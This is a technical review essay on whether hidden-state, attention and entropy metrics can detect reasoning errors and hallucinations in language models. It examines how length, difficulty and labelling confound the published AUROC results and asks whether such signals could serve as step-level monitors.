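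The researchers tested this on three models with about 14 billion parameters: a distilled DeepSeek model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B. Each model wrote five traces for every problem from GPQA-Diamond, the 2025 AIME and a set of 180 route-planning problems. As expected, traces with right answers had higher Net and Aligned Change and lower Cumulative Change. The average AUROC across models and tests was 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change and 0.73 for Aligned Change.

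More movement is a good sign in StALT and a bad sign in Cumulative Change, but both findings can hold because the two measure movement on different scales. StALT averages the jumps between neighbouring tokens, while Cumulative Change adds up shifts in the average state over thousands of tokens. A trace can have large jumps between tokens while its average state shifts little.

Output-confidence measures compare better with the new scores than the reported averages suggest. Vilas and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.59 for the gap between the two highest token scores, 0.49 for perplexity and 0.44 for entropy. They reversed the sign of Cumulative Change, because low values predict right answers, but apparently did not do the same for entropy. For Phi-4 on GPQA, entropy has an AUROC of 0.23 and correlates negatively with accuracy, so high entropy goes with wrong answers, as expected. Reversing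 its sign gives an AUROC of 0.77, higher than the 0.74 for each of the three new scores on the same answers.

Reversed entropy averages about 0.57 across all nine combinations, so the new scores are still clearly better on average, although the baseline is weak. The researchers took entropy from a single token after the words "Final Answer:", and in some cases that token may be just formatting. Their results table also appears to contain a copying error, since Phi-4 has identical values for Net and Aligned Change on two of the three tests.

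### How length enters the three scores

Cumulative Change is a sum, so it grows with every additional segment. Vilas and colleagues divide Net Change by the number of segments to control for length, but this can make longer traces score lower, because the distance between start and end doesn't generally grow in proportion to length. If that distance is 6, a trace with 3 segments scores 2 and a trace with 30 segments scores 0.2.

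Aligned Change also tends to fall in longer traces, even though it is an average of similarities. If all steps are equally long and point in unrelated directions, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with their sum, where n is the number of steps. That is 0.32 for 10 steps and 0.16 for 40, although the longer trace wanders no more than the shorter one.

All three scores would therefore separate right from wrong answers to some extent if wrong traces were simply longer. The researchers report no AUROC for length. They show that picking the shortest of five answers is less accurate on average than taking a majority vote, but this compares answers to the same problem, while their AUROCs pool problems of different difficulty.

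The early measurements avoid most of this length problem. Every 500 tokens, the researchers recomputed Net Change and Cumulative Change from the text so far, treating the latest segment as the last one. Traces still running at the same checkpoint have the same number of segments. AUROC rose above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens, which is better than chance but well below the full-trace results. Some of the drop must come from seeing less text, so we can't use it to work out how much of the full-trace result is due to length.

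Aligned Change cannot run live because it compares every step with the position at the end of the trace, so the researchers left it out of the early test. Net Change and Cumulative Change can run live, but their 500-token segments limit how quickly they can react to a single wrong step.

### Where the 70% saving comes from

Vilas and colleagues claim that their scores reduce token use by up to 70% compared with writing five complete answers to every problem and taking a majority vote. Their system writes one answer at a time and accepts the first whose score passes a threshold. If none of the five passes, it takes the majority vote. On average, this saved 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The system never stops a failing answer early, so the saving comes entirely from writing fewer answers.

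The largest token saving, 70.6%, came from Net Change with the distilled DeepSeek model on route planning. The system accepted an early answer for 99.4% of these problems, and only 28.7% of the accepted answers were right. Accuracy was slightly higher than with majority voting (28.6% against 27.5%), but the score filtered out almost no errors. Always accepting the first answer would save about 80% of the tokens without any metric, but the comparison does not include this baseline.

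Aligned Change did more with Phi-4 on GPQA. The system based on it accepted early answers for 45% of the problems, and 88% of those answers were right, compared with 70% for majority voting on all problems. The accepted problems may have been easier, but picking out reliable answers is what the method needs to do. Overall accuracy stayed about the same (69.6%), and the saving was much smaller, at 14.5%.

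The largest gain in accuracy, from 70% to 84.1% for Qwen3-14B on the AIME, is hard to interpret because there were only 30 problems, and the system needed some of them, with their correct answers, to set its threshold. The system's results seem to come from test groups of 21 problems, while the result for majority voting covers all 30. Three more correct answers in a group of 21 would be enough to produce the gain.

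The researchers also used a classifier trained on labelled traces to choose the most promising of five traces after 2,000 tokens. This saved 61% of the tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.1 points. This experiment is closer to a live monitor, but it doesn't test the formulas alone because the classifier was trained on labels.

### The size of the hidden state

The norm of a hidden state is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5. Computing the norm takes only one pass over the entries, so it is one of the metrics that need the least computation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the norm shows how intensely a model is reasoning.

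The researchers first looked for signs of reasoning with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. They had models answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, and labelled the features that were much more active in the reasoned responses as reasoning features. In Qwen3 models, both these features and the norm rose sharply in about the last quarter of the layers.

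A theorem links the two. Let Δ be the squared norm of the average hidden state with reasoning, minus the squared norm of the average hidden state without it. The total increase in the activity of the reasoning features, A, then satisfies

c₁√(Δ − e) ≤ A ≤ c₂√(Δ + e)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and e collects the approximation errors. The argument is essentially Pythagoras' theorem. It assumes that reasoning adds a component at nearly a right angle to the hidden state the model would have anyway, and that the features are nearly at right angles to each other. The squares of the two components then add up, so a larger reasoning component makes the whole vector longer.

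The researchers' measurements suggest that the assumptions hold approximately in the last quarter of the layers. The base component had a norm of about 186, the reasoning component had a norm of about 117, and their cosine similarity was 0.057. Their sum has a norm of about 225, so adding the reasoning component makes the vector about 21% longer.

The bounds may still be far apart, because the upper constant contains the square root of the number of active reasoning features. If all 668 features that the researchers identified were active, the upper bound would be about 26 times the lower one. More importantly for error detection, the theorem compares responses with and without reasoning, so it doesn't cover the difference between right and wrong reasoning.

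### What happens when high-norm states are weakened

To test whether the model needs its high-norm states, Zhang and colleagues shrank them to a tenth of their size in the last quarter of the layers. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen tokens. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-14B when the intervention affected 1% of tokens in each of those layers:

| Test | No intervention | Random tokens weakened | High-norm tokens weakened |
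|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.3% | 43.3% | 30.1% |
| GPQA | 58.8% | 46.8% | 11.4% |
| GSM8K | 96.1% | 90.3% | 86.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.6% | 60.2% | 50.9% |

High-norm states matter more than random ones, but the intervention also changes them more. Shrinking a vector to a tenth of its length removes 270 from a norm of 300 but only 180 from a norm of 200. Removing an equal amount from both groups would be a fairer comparison.

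The damage also extends beyond reasoning. In one example, the researchers weakened 4.5% of tokens, selected by norm, and the model produced fragments and repeated symbols. When they weakened 13% of tokens at random, the text was also badly garbled but still reached the correct result. This shows that the model needs high-norm states to write coherent text. That doesn't mean a high norm indicates a correct step, since a fluent but wrong derivation may depend on these states just as much.

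### A sign of reasoning is not yet a sign of correct reasoning

Either a low or a high norm could plausibly signal an error. If the norm measures how hard the model is working, a low norm might mean that the model isn't thinking enough. But in the last layers, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the entropy of the model's final prediction. The model therefore tends to be less sure how to continue at tokens with a high norm, and entropy monitors treat this uncertainty as a warning. The total norm per response was also higher on AIME and GPQA than on easier benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues say that the norm measures the intensity of deliberation, not factual correctness.

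Their method for selecting answers adds up the norms over all tokens and the later two-thirds of the layers, then picks the candidate with the highest total. This strongly favours long responses. At a single layer, a 2,000-token response with an average norm of 200 totals 400,000, while a 1,500-token response with an average norm of 250 totals 375,000. The method did better than the average candidate, although Furuya and Tanimura found that shorter traces were more often correct. These results may be compatible, because the first compares answers to the same problem and the second compares answers across all problems.

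Zhang and colleagues also use the norm during generation. They flag a token if its norm exceeds the sequence's upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. With quartiles of 200 and 220, the threshold would be 250. At these tokens, they either run the hidden state through the same layer again or add a similar high-norm state from earlier in the response. Together with answer selection, these methods improved accuracy by an average of 4.5% relative to the starting accuracy. The threshold adapts to each response, which would also be practical for a monitor. But high norms mark places where the model may benefit from more computation, including some steps it would have got right anyway.

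Experiments with StALT show that a sign of reasoning can weaken while accuracy rises. Furuya and Tanimura gave Qwen3-4B part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. Accuracy rose as they included more of the solution, but StALT fell among both right and wrong answers. When they trained the same model on worked solutions, accuracy on those problems improved slightly while StALT declined steadily. On GPQA, switching on thinking mode raised accuracy substantially but lowered StALT to the level of the base model.

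The researchers explain the results with worked solutions by saying that a model has less internal work to do once it has seen a solution. For GPQA, they suggest that the longer trace contains many tokens that recall knowledge, which lower the average movement per token. If these explanations are right, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has failed to reason, because it may not need to reason or may be recalling facts. A monitor based on such a score should work best where errors come mainly from too little reasoning. It would miss a model that does a lot of internal work based on a wrong assumption.

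### Attention as a graph

Unlike attention entropy, the measures in *Geometry of Reason* (2026) depend on which tokens receive the attention. They treat attention as a graph in which each token is a node, and the weight of the connection between two tokens is the average of the attention in each direction. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so one direction is always zero, and an attention share of 0.8 becomes a weight of 0.4.

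The graph's Laplacian is a matrix built from these weights. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of one token's connections, and each other entry is minus the weight between two tokens. The Laplacian measures how much a quantity x differs between connected tokens:

roughness = sum over connected pairs of weight × (difference in x)²

Suppose three tokens in a row have a weight of 0.4 between neighbours and no connection between the first and the last. If one entry of the hidden state has the values 1, 2 and 3 at these tokens, the roughness is 0.4 × 1² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.8. If the values are 3, 0 and 3, it is 0.4 × 3² + 0.4 × 3² = 7.2.

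The eigenvectors of the Laplacian are basic patterns from which any set of values can be built, much as a sound can be built from pure tones. The eigenvalues act as frequencies. For the three tokens, the patterns are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with frequencies of 0, 0.4 and 1.2. The high-frequency energy ratio is

energy in patterns above a chosen frequency / total energy

where energy again means the sum of squares, added up over all entries of the hidden state. If only the third pattern counts as high-frequency, the ratio is 0 for the values 1, 2 and 3, and one third for 3, 0 and 3. A low ratio means that tokens connected by attention have similar hidden states. The ratio is meant to capture whether the parts of an argument fit together, which attention entropy cannot show.

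It also takes more computation than the other metrics. The number of operations needed to find all the patterns grows with the cube of the number of tokens, so a trace of 10,000 tokens takes on the order of a trillion operations per layer. Each new token adds connections to the graph, so a live monitor would have to update the patterns continually or use an approximation.

### Validity or authorship?

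*Geometry of Reason* uses spectral measures such as this ratio to separate valid from invalid mathematical proofs. With tuned thresholds, accuracy was 85% to 96%, depending on the model. On held-out data it was 73.6% to 83.5%. Accuracy typically drops like this when a threshold was chosen and first tested on the same examples, because the threshold also fits chance features of those examples. The held-out figures better indicate performance on new proofs, and they would still be impressive for a single formula.

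But humans wrote most of the valid proofs, while models wrote the invalid ones. The measure might therefore respond to differences in style, such as notation, length or how familiar the text is to the network. Suppose humans wrote 90% of the valid proofs and the two classes are equally large. A score that perfectly separated human from model writing, with no other information about validity, would classify 95% of all proofs correctly. Testing on held-out proofs doesn't rule this out, because authorship and validity are correlated there too.

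The author ran two controls for this. One compares 16 valid with 16 invalid proofs, all written by models. This is the right comparison, but the sample is very small. With 16 proofs in each class, a useless score would have an AUROC between 0.30 and 0.70 in about 95% of samples. If a researcher also picked the best of several measures and dozens of layers on the same 32 proofs, a higher value could easily arise by chance.

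The other control compares 40 deliberately corrupted human proofs with their originals, which have the same human style and nearly the same wording. However, an artificial change can stand out for reasons unrelated to logic, such as a symbol that no longer fits its context. Making equally visible changes to other human proofs while keeping them valid would show whether the measure reacts to the error or to the edit. Artificial errors may also be easier to detect than the ones models make themselves, which usually follow smoothly from the preceding text.

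The labels are another problem. A proof-checking program can reject sound mathematics for technical reasons, such as a time limit, so the author relabelled some rejected proofs as valid. This is reasonable if reviewers judge the proofs without knowing their scores. But if they review only the rejected proofs that a measure classified as valid, relabelling can raise the measure's accuracy but not lower it. For example, suppose a measure classifies 80 of 100 proofs correctly, and 10 of its 20 mistakes are rejected proofs that it classified as valid. If reviewers check only those 10 and relabel 5, accuracy rises to 85% without any change in the measure.

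Most of the valid examples are human proofs, which the network can only have read, so they show how it processes finished text. A live monitor has to judge text that the network is producing itself. Classifying whole proofs also differs from finding the first erroneous step, the task on which a later study tested the spectral measures.

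## Are the metrics detecting errors, or only length, difficulty and wording?

Some of the metrics carry information about errors, but length and difficulty inflate many of the published AUROCs. On short factual questions, counting the tokens in an answer detects errors about as well as some elaborate scores based on hidden states. On maths problems, token entropy is usually higher in wrong answers than in right answers to the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the difference.

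### How a confound produces a good AUROC

A confound is a property, such as length, that goes with both the metric and the errors. Suppose a model answers one easy and one hard question ten times each, and the metric is simply the number of tokens in the answer:

| Question | Lengths of right answers | Lengths of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 110, 120, 140, 150, 160, 170, 190, 200 | 130, 180 |
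| Hard | 630, 680 | 610, 620, 640, 650, 660, 670, 690, 700 |

Within each question, the metric does no better than chance. The wrong answer is longer in 8 of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the questions gives 100 pairs. In 64 of them, the wrong answer is to the hard question and the right answer is to the easy one, and the wrong answer is always longer. In the 32 pairs from the same question, the wrong answer is longer 16 times. In the remaining 4, the wrong answer is to the easy question and the right answer is to the hard one, and the wrong answer is never longer. The wrong answer is therefore longer in 80 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

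Flagging every answer over 400 tokens would catch eight of the ten errors and flag two of the ten right answers. But it would flag every answer to the hard question and none to the easy one, so it couldn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. Any internal metric that rises with length or difficulty would have the same problem.

The more questions a test has, the smaller the share of pairs that come from the same question. With 500 questions and ten right and ten wrong answers to each, that share is 0.2%, so a pooled AUROC is based almost entirely on comparisons between answers to different questions.

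Wording can confound the metrics, as length can. For example, the last token of the prompt accounted for most of the differences in sparsity between benchmarks. In *Geometry of Reason*, the valid and invalid proofs were mostly written by different authors, so their wording may have differed too.

### Labels based on word overlap

Length can also enter through the labels. To compute an AUROC, researchers have to decide which answers are right, and for factual questions they often do so by comparing words. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a reference answer. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score combines the two:

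ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the publication year of *Pride and Prejudice*. The reference answer is "1813", and the model replies with a correct twelve-word sentence that ends in this year. Precision is 1/12 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.15, which counts as an error at a common threshold of 0.3. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of more than five words falls below this threshold. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

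To find out how much this matters, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets: NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge of meaning. Human annotators also checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and confirmed 40% of the errors marked by ROUGE-L and 74% of those marked by the judge. The researchers deliberately included answers on which the two labels disagreed, so these percentages don't estimate error rates over all answers. In the full results, ROUGE-L also marked fewer answers correct than the judge did. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral got 39.0% of NQ-Open right according to the judge and 7.8% according to ROUGE-L.

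The choice of labels changed the AUROC of the same score on the same answers. For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower value; relative to the ROUGE-L figure, the drop is 31%. For Llama, perplexity's average AUROC hardly changed (0.715 and 0.725), so the size of the distortion depends on the model.

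The flawed ROUGE-L labels raised the AUROC of answer length more than that of any other measure. The number of tokens in Mistral's answers had an average AUROC of 0.908 with these labels, higher than any of the elaborate scores, but only 0.644 with the judge's labels. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, and AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 although the repetition added no new claims.

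### When the labels and the metric share a bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why flawed labels help some scores more than others. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the metric, they only pull its AUROC toward 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. The team's formula then simplifies to

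measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. The factor is the same for every metric, so their ranking changes only by chance.

This no longer holds if one property influences both the labelling errors and the metric. Suppose all reference answers are single words and every answer contains the right word. ROUGE-L then marks answers of up to five words as right and longer ones as wrong. With these labels, length has an AUROC of 1, even though none of the answers is wrong.

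Scores based on probabilities can depend on length too. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. At 0.9 per token, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens but 0.005 for fifty, so a long answer looks uncertain even if no single token does. Perplexity averages over the tokens, which removes this direct dependence.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, using seven methods to label answers as correct or incorrect. Answer length alone was competitive with the other scores when labels were based on word overlap, but came last when other language models judged the answers. These models' judgments also agreed best with those of human annotators, who checked 450 answers.

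A judge can introduce its own biases. If the same model supplies both the metric and the labels, a misconception could make it confident in a wrong answer and also lead it to label that answer correct. Maths benchmarks avoid the problem of word overlap by checking the final answer, but a token limit can still make the labels depend on length, because a trace that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong.

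### Length against elaborate scores

Length still detects errors fairly well when the judge's labels are used. The table gives average AUROCs over the three datasets in *The Illusion of Progress*, with five example answers in each prompt. Length-normalised entropy measures uncertainty over ten sampled answers, after correcting their probabilities for length. Eigenscore measures how spread out the hidden states of the ten answers are, and effective rank estimates how many dimensions the hidden states use.

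| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths over several answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, the length of one answer matches Eigenscore and beats perplexity. For Llama, the length of one answer is clearly worse than both, and only the spread of lengths over several answers matches Eigenscore. That spread is probably also a crude test of consistency, because a model whose answers to one question range from two words to forty is likely giving different answers.

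Refusals may explain part of Llama's result. The researchers count a refusal as an error, and a sentence explaining that the model lacks information is longer than an answer that gives only a name or a date. Llama refused 19% of the NQ-Open questions and 22% of the SQuAD questions, but only 2% of the TriviaQA questions, where length predicted errors least well (0.640, compared with about 0.69 on the other two). Refusals can be recognised without an internal metric. Mistral refused far less often, so refusals can't explain its results.

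Much of Eigenscore's performance may come from answer length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Any good detector's scores would correlate somewhat with length, because wrong answers tend to be longer and should score higher. But if two scores each have an AUROC of around 0.7, their shared link to correctness alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

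### Longer answers have more room for errors

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores with a plain token count. One dataset, RAGTruth, contains summaries and other texts that models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked every passage that the documents didn't support. Among Llama-2-13B's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth contained such a passage, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

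Longer responses can be more likely to contain an error even if the model writes them just as reliably as short ones. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of eighteen-sentence responses would contain at least one. Similarly, a maths solution with more steps has more chances of a wrong step.

Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any uncertainty score. When the researchers compared only responses in the same fifth by length, token count's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, as expected if the groups remove most of the variation in length.

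The same comparison gave mixed results for the other scores. For Mistral-7B, the probability of the whole response and a related score kept AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five groups, so they contain information beyond length. For both Llama-2 models, these two scores fell to chance or below. AttentionScore, a formula based on how much attention each token gives to itself, had the second-highest AUROC for Llama-2-13B (0.69). It sums values over all tokens, so it grows with the amount of text, and its average correlation with token count was 0.61. But its AUROC within the groups rose with length from 0.50 to 0.77, so in long responses it reflected more than length.

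*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) reports that a spurious correlation in RAGTruth also accounts for much of the performance of leading detectors. Controlling for it left these detectors no better than linear probes.

Grouping responses by length does not control for difficulty or type of task. Responses within a group can still differ in length, as in the length test for StALT.

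### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing several answers to the same question keeps difficulty, subject and wording constant. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled twenty answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 problems in MATH500. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 problems. Mean token entropy was higher in the wrong answers on 88% of these problems, and the median increase was 84%. Across all answers to all problems, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.677 for the highest entropy at any token.

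The 88% compares averages, so it isn't directly comparable with the pooled AUROC, which is much lower. For each problem, the researchers averaged entropy over all tokens in the right answers and over all tokens in the wrong ones, which hides how much individual answers overlap. Suppose a problem has ten right and ten wrong answers, and entropy follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The wrong answers would have the higher average 88% of the time even if a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one only 64% of the time. With two answers in one group and eighteen in the other, the 64% would become 73%. Within a problem, entropy may therefore separate right from wrong answers no better than it does in the pooled data, and could do worse.

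Still, the result shows that difficulty can't fully explain entropy's performance on these problems. Ding and colleagues also found that wrong answers had lower entropy on problems the model rarely solved than on problems it usually solved. If entropy measured only difficulty, it should be highest on the hardest problems. This pattern means a monitor would have the most trouble detecting errors on the problems where they are most common.

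The comparison doesn't control for length, and wrong answers to a problem may be longer than right ones. Format may also confound it. The labels come from a program that looks for a boxed final answer, so a response that rambles without giving one counts as wrong and may well have high entropy too. Comparing answers to the same problem after the same number of tokens would help control for length, as *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* did for its count of active neurons.

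### Holding correctness fixed

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) uses a score that answer length can't directly affect, because it depends only on the first meaningful token. The score is calculated by taking the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens at that position, dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1, so a high value means high confidence. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement among sampled answers, which required ten extra answers per question.

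The score could still merely reflect length if models write longer answers when they are unsure. Its correlation with length was between −0.11 and −0.25. But wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident, which produces a negative correlation even if length is otherwise unrelated to the score. Gabriel and Wang therefore recalculated the correlation between score and length, controlling both for correctness. On PopQA, it shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, it was −0.05 for Qwen but still about −0.18 for Llama and Mistral.

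These figures rule out a strong linear correlation with length like Eigenscore's. A monitor needs the score to separate right from wrong answers of equal length, which the figures don't directly test. The score probably does separate them, because length accounts for at most 6.5% of its variation.

The test doesn't control for difficulty, because each question has only one scored answer per model. A question about an obscure person may produce both low confidence and an error. The test also covers only short factual answers, so it doesn't measure how much a similar score would depend on length in a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

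### When a confounded metric is still useful

A confounded metric can be a useful sign of risk that takes little computation, provided the mix of questions, the model, the prompt and the token limit stay the same. In the example with two questions, an operator who sends every answer of more than 400 tokens to a reviewer would catch eight of ten errors, and it wouldn't matter that the monitor responds only to length. But if the system later receives only hard questions, the same monitor will flag every answer, and if it receives only easy ones, the monitor will flag none and miss every error.

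Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, propose response length as a risk signal for models that interpret chest X-rays. They report AUROCs of up to 0.908, but their test mixed three kinds of query that differ greatly in both length and error rate. These are the figures for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Query | Average length in characters | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Is a particular finding present? | 187 | 20.8% |
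| Describe all findings | 1,229 | 95.7% |
| Suggest possible diagnoses | 1,834 | 97.2% |

Ranking this model's responses by query type alone would give an AUROC of 0.91, so a hospital could get about the same warning before the model writes anything. If the hospital used the system only to describe findings, nearly every response would contain an error, and the pooled AUROC would no longer indicate how well length detects errors.

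Even on a stable workload, an internal metric is worth using only if it improves on predictions made from the confound alone. In Liu's GSM8K test, entropy added almost nothing to a classifier that already used length. Live monitoring is a partial exception, because the final length isn't known while the model is writing. After 500 tokens, all traces still running have the same token count, so an internal metric that differs between them could add information that the count can't.

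A confounded metric is poor evidence of what a model is computing. Janiak and colleagues originally suggested that a low effective rank may indicate hallucination, because the model could be ignoring important parts of its input. Effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers with ROUGE-L labels, which seemed to support the idea, but only 0.678 with the judge's labels. Answer length alone had 0.934 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.634 with the judge's. Effective rank is partly tied to length by arithmetic, since the hidden states of ten tokens can't span more than ten dimensions, so longer answers can reach a higher effective rank whatever the model is doing. Wrong answers also tended to be longer, so their effective rank would tend to be higher, which is the opposite of what Janiak and colleagues suggested.

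## Can an alarm sound at the right step without too many false alarms?

No hand-designed metric has yet done this well. On ProcessBench, where the alarm has to come at the first erroneous step, a classifier that combines spectral measures of attention scored only 0.326 out of 1. AUROC also doesn't reflect two problems for a live monitor. When errors are rare, even a modest false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in the same trace.

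### How ProcessBench scores an alarm

The experts who labelled ProcessBench could see a reference solution and looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions. Solutions have between five and nine steps on average. Zheng and colleagues found that a large proportion of first errors occur in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps on the olympiad-level sets. Even experts find it hard to identify the first wrong step. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the faulty ones.

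The benchmark's score combines two shares. S is the share of sound solutions in which the monitor raises no alarm, and F is the share of faulty solutions in which its first alarm comes at the step the experts marked:

score = 2 × S × F / (S + F)

The score is the harmonic mean of S and F, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an S of 100% and an F of 0%, so it scores 0. An alarm one step late counts as a miss, although it could still be useful.

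A monitor can score above 0 by guessing, without looking at the reasoning. Suppose a quarter of all first errors fall on the second step, and a monitor flags the second step in a random two-thirds of solutions and flags nothing in the rest. S is then 33% and F is 17%, which gives a score of 0.22.

For this test, a method has to turn its step scores into a single alarm. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a checker to estimate the probability that the reasoning so far is valid, and flags the first step where that probability drops below 0.5. A hand-designed metric has no such natural threshold, so researchers have to set one using labelled solutions.

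### Spectral measures on single steps

*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) tested the spectral measures from *Geometry of Reason* on this task. The researchers took 1,994 ProcessBench solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and passed each one through the model that wrote it. The solutions form 22 sets, each containing one model's solutions to one benchmark.

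*Geometry of Reason* applies a threshold to one measure at one layer. The new study trained a logistic classifier on five spectral measures from every layer, a total of 140 or 160 numbers per step. The classifier is therefore a trained probe with hand-designed inputs, and a threshold on a single measure would probably do worse. The inputs depend only on the text up to the end of the step, so a live monitor could compute them.

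For comparison, the study trained three probes on hidden states from the last layer. It also tested whether a further hand-designed quantity, the curvature of the attention graph, improved each method:

| Input to the classifier | Score | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral measures from every layer | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Hidden state at the step's last token, linear classifier | 0.183 | 0.191 |
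| Hidden state at the step's last token, small neural network | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| Hidden states at all tokens of the step (ReProbe) | 0.293 | 0.347 |

A monitor that scores 0.326 is unlikely to be useful. If it raises no alarm on half of the sound solutions, it finds the right step in only 24% of the faulty ones. If it raised no false alarms at all, it would find the right step in at most about 20%. The linear probe scores below 0.22, the score a monitor could get by guessing in the example above.

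The spectral measures did at least as well as the probes on hidden states, but the set-up favours methods with few inputs. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each set, on about 13 to 98 solutions at a time. A linear probe with up to 4,096 inputs can easily fit accidental features of so few examples. They also chose each threshold on the training solutions, so it may be wrong if the classifier fits those solutions too closely. The scores aren't comparable with published ProcessBench results, which pool the solutions of all models.

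### What curvature adds

Curvature compares a connection between two tokens with the connections next to it. Suppose token A attends to token B. The neighbouring connections are those from later tokens to A and those from B to earlier tokens. If a is the attention share of a connection, its weight is w = −ln a, so a weak connection has a large weight. Then

curvature = 2 − √w × (sum of 1/√w over the neighbouring connections)

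If A gives B a share of 0.5 and two neighbouring connections also have shares of 0.5, the curvature is 0. If A gives B only 0.1, the curvature falls to about −1.6. A low value can indicate a weak link between two strong ones, and the hope is that such bottlenecks are more common when the reasoning breaks down. But curvature also falls when there are more neighbouring connections. With ten of them, all of the same strength as the connection from A to B, it is −8, even though there is no weak link.

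The researchers recorded the minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum curvature at each layer, so that the number of inputs was fixed. Adding these values raised the spectral classifier's score in 18 of the 22 sets. Adding the same number of values taken directly from the attention shares lowered the score to 0.317, so having more inputs doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Part of the improvement could come from the step's position, because the number of neighbouring connections changes as the text grows and errors are more common at some steps than at others. The study didn't test this with a classifier given only the step number.

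### Simpler scores on single steps

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, tested six formulas that don't need a trained classifier. A process reward model, which is a language model trained to judge single steps, supplied the labels, so the results include its mistakes. These are the AUROCs for token entropy and the two Chain-of-Embedding scores, on GSM8K, MATH500 and MinervaMATH, a set of harder quantitative problems:

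| Model | Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | MinervaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Token entropy | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| | CoE-C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | CoE-R | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| | CoE-C | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| | CoE-R | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | Token entropy | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| | CoE-C | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | CoE-R | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

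Entropy performs worse on harder problems in all three models. Results are weaker still at a fixed threshold that lets 95% of sound steps pass, where the six formulas catch between 1% and 22% of faulty steps, depending on the model and benchmark. Flagging 5% of steps at random would catch 5% of the faulty ones. If a monitor flags 5% of sound steps independently, it raises a false alarm in about a third of sound eight-step solutions.

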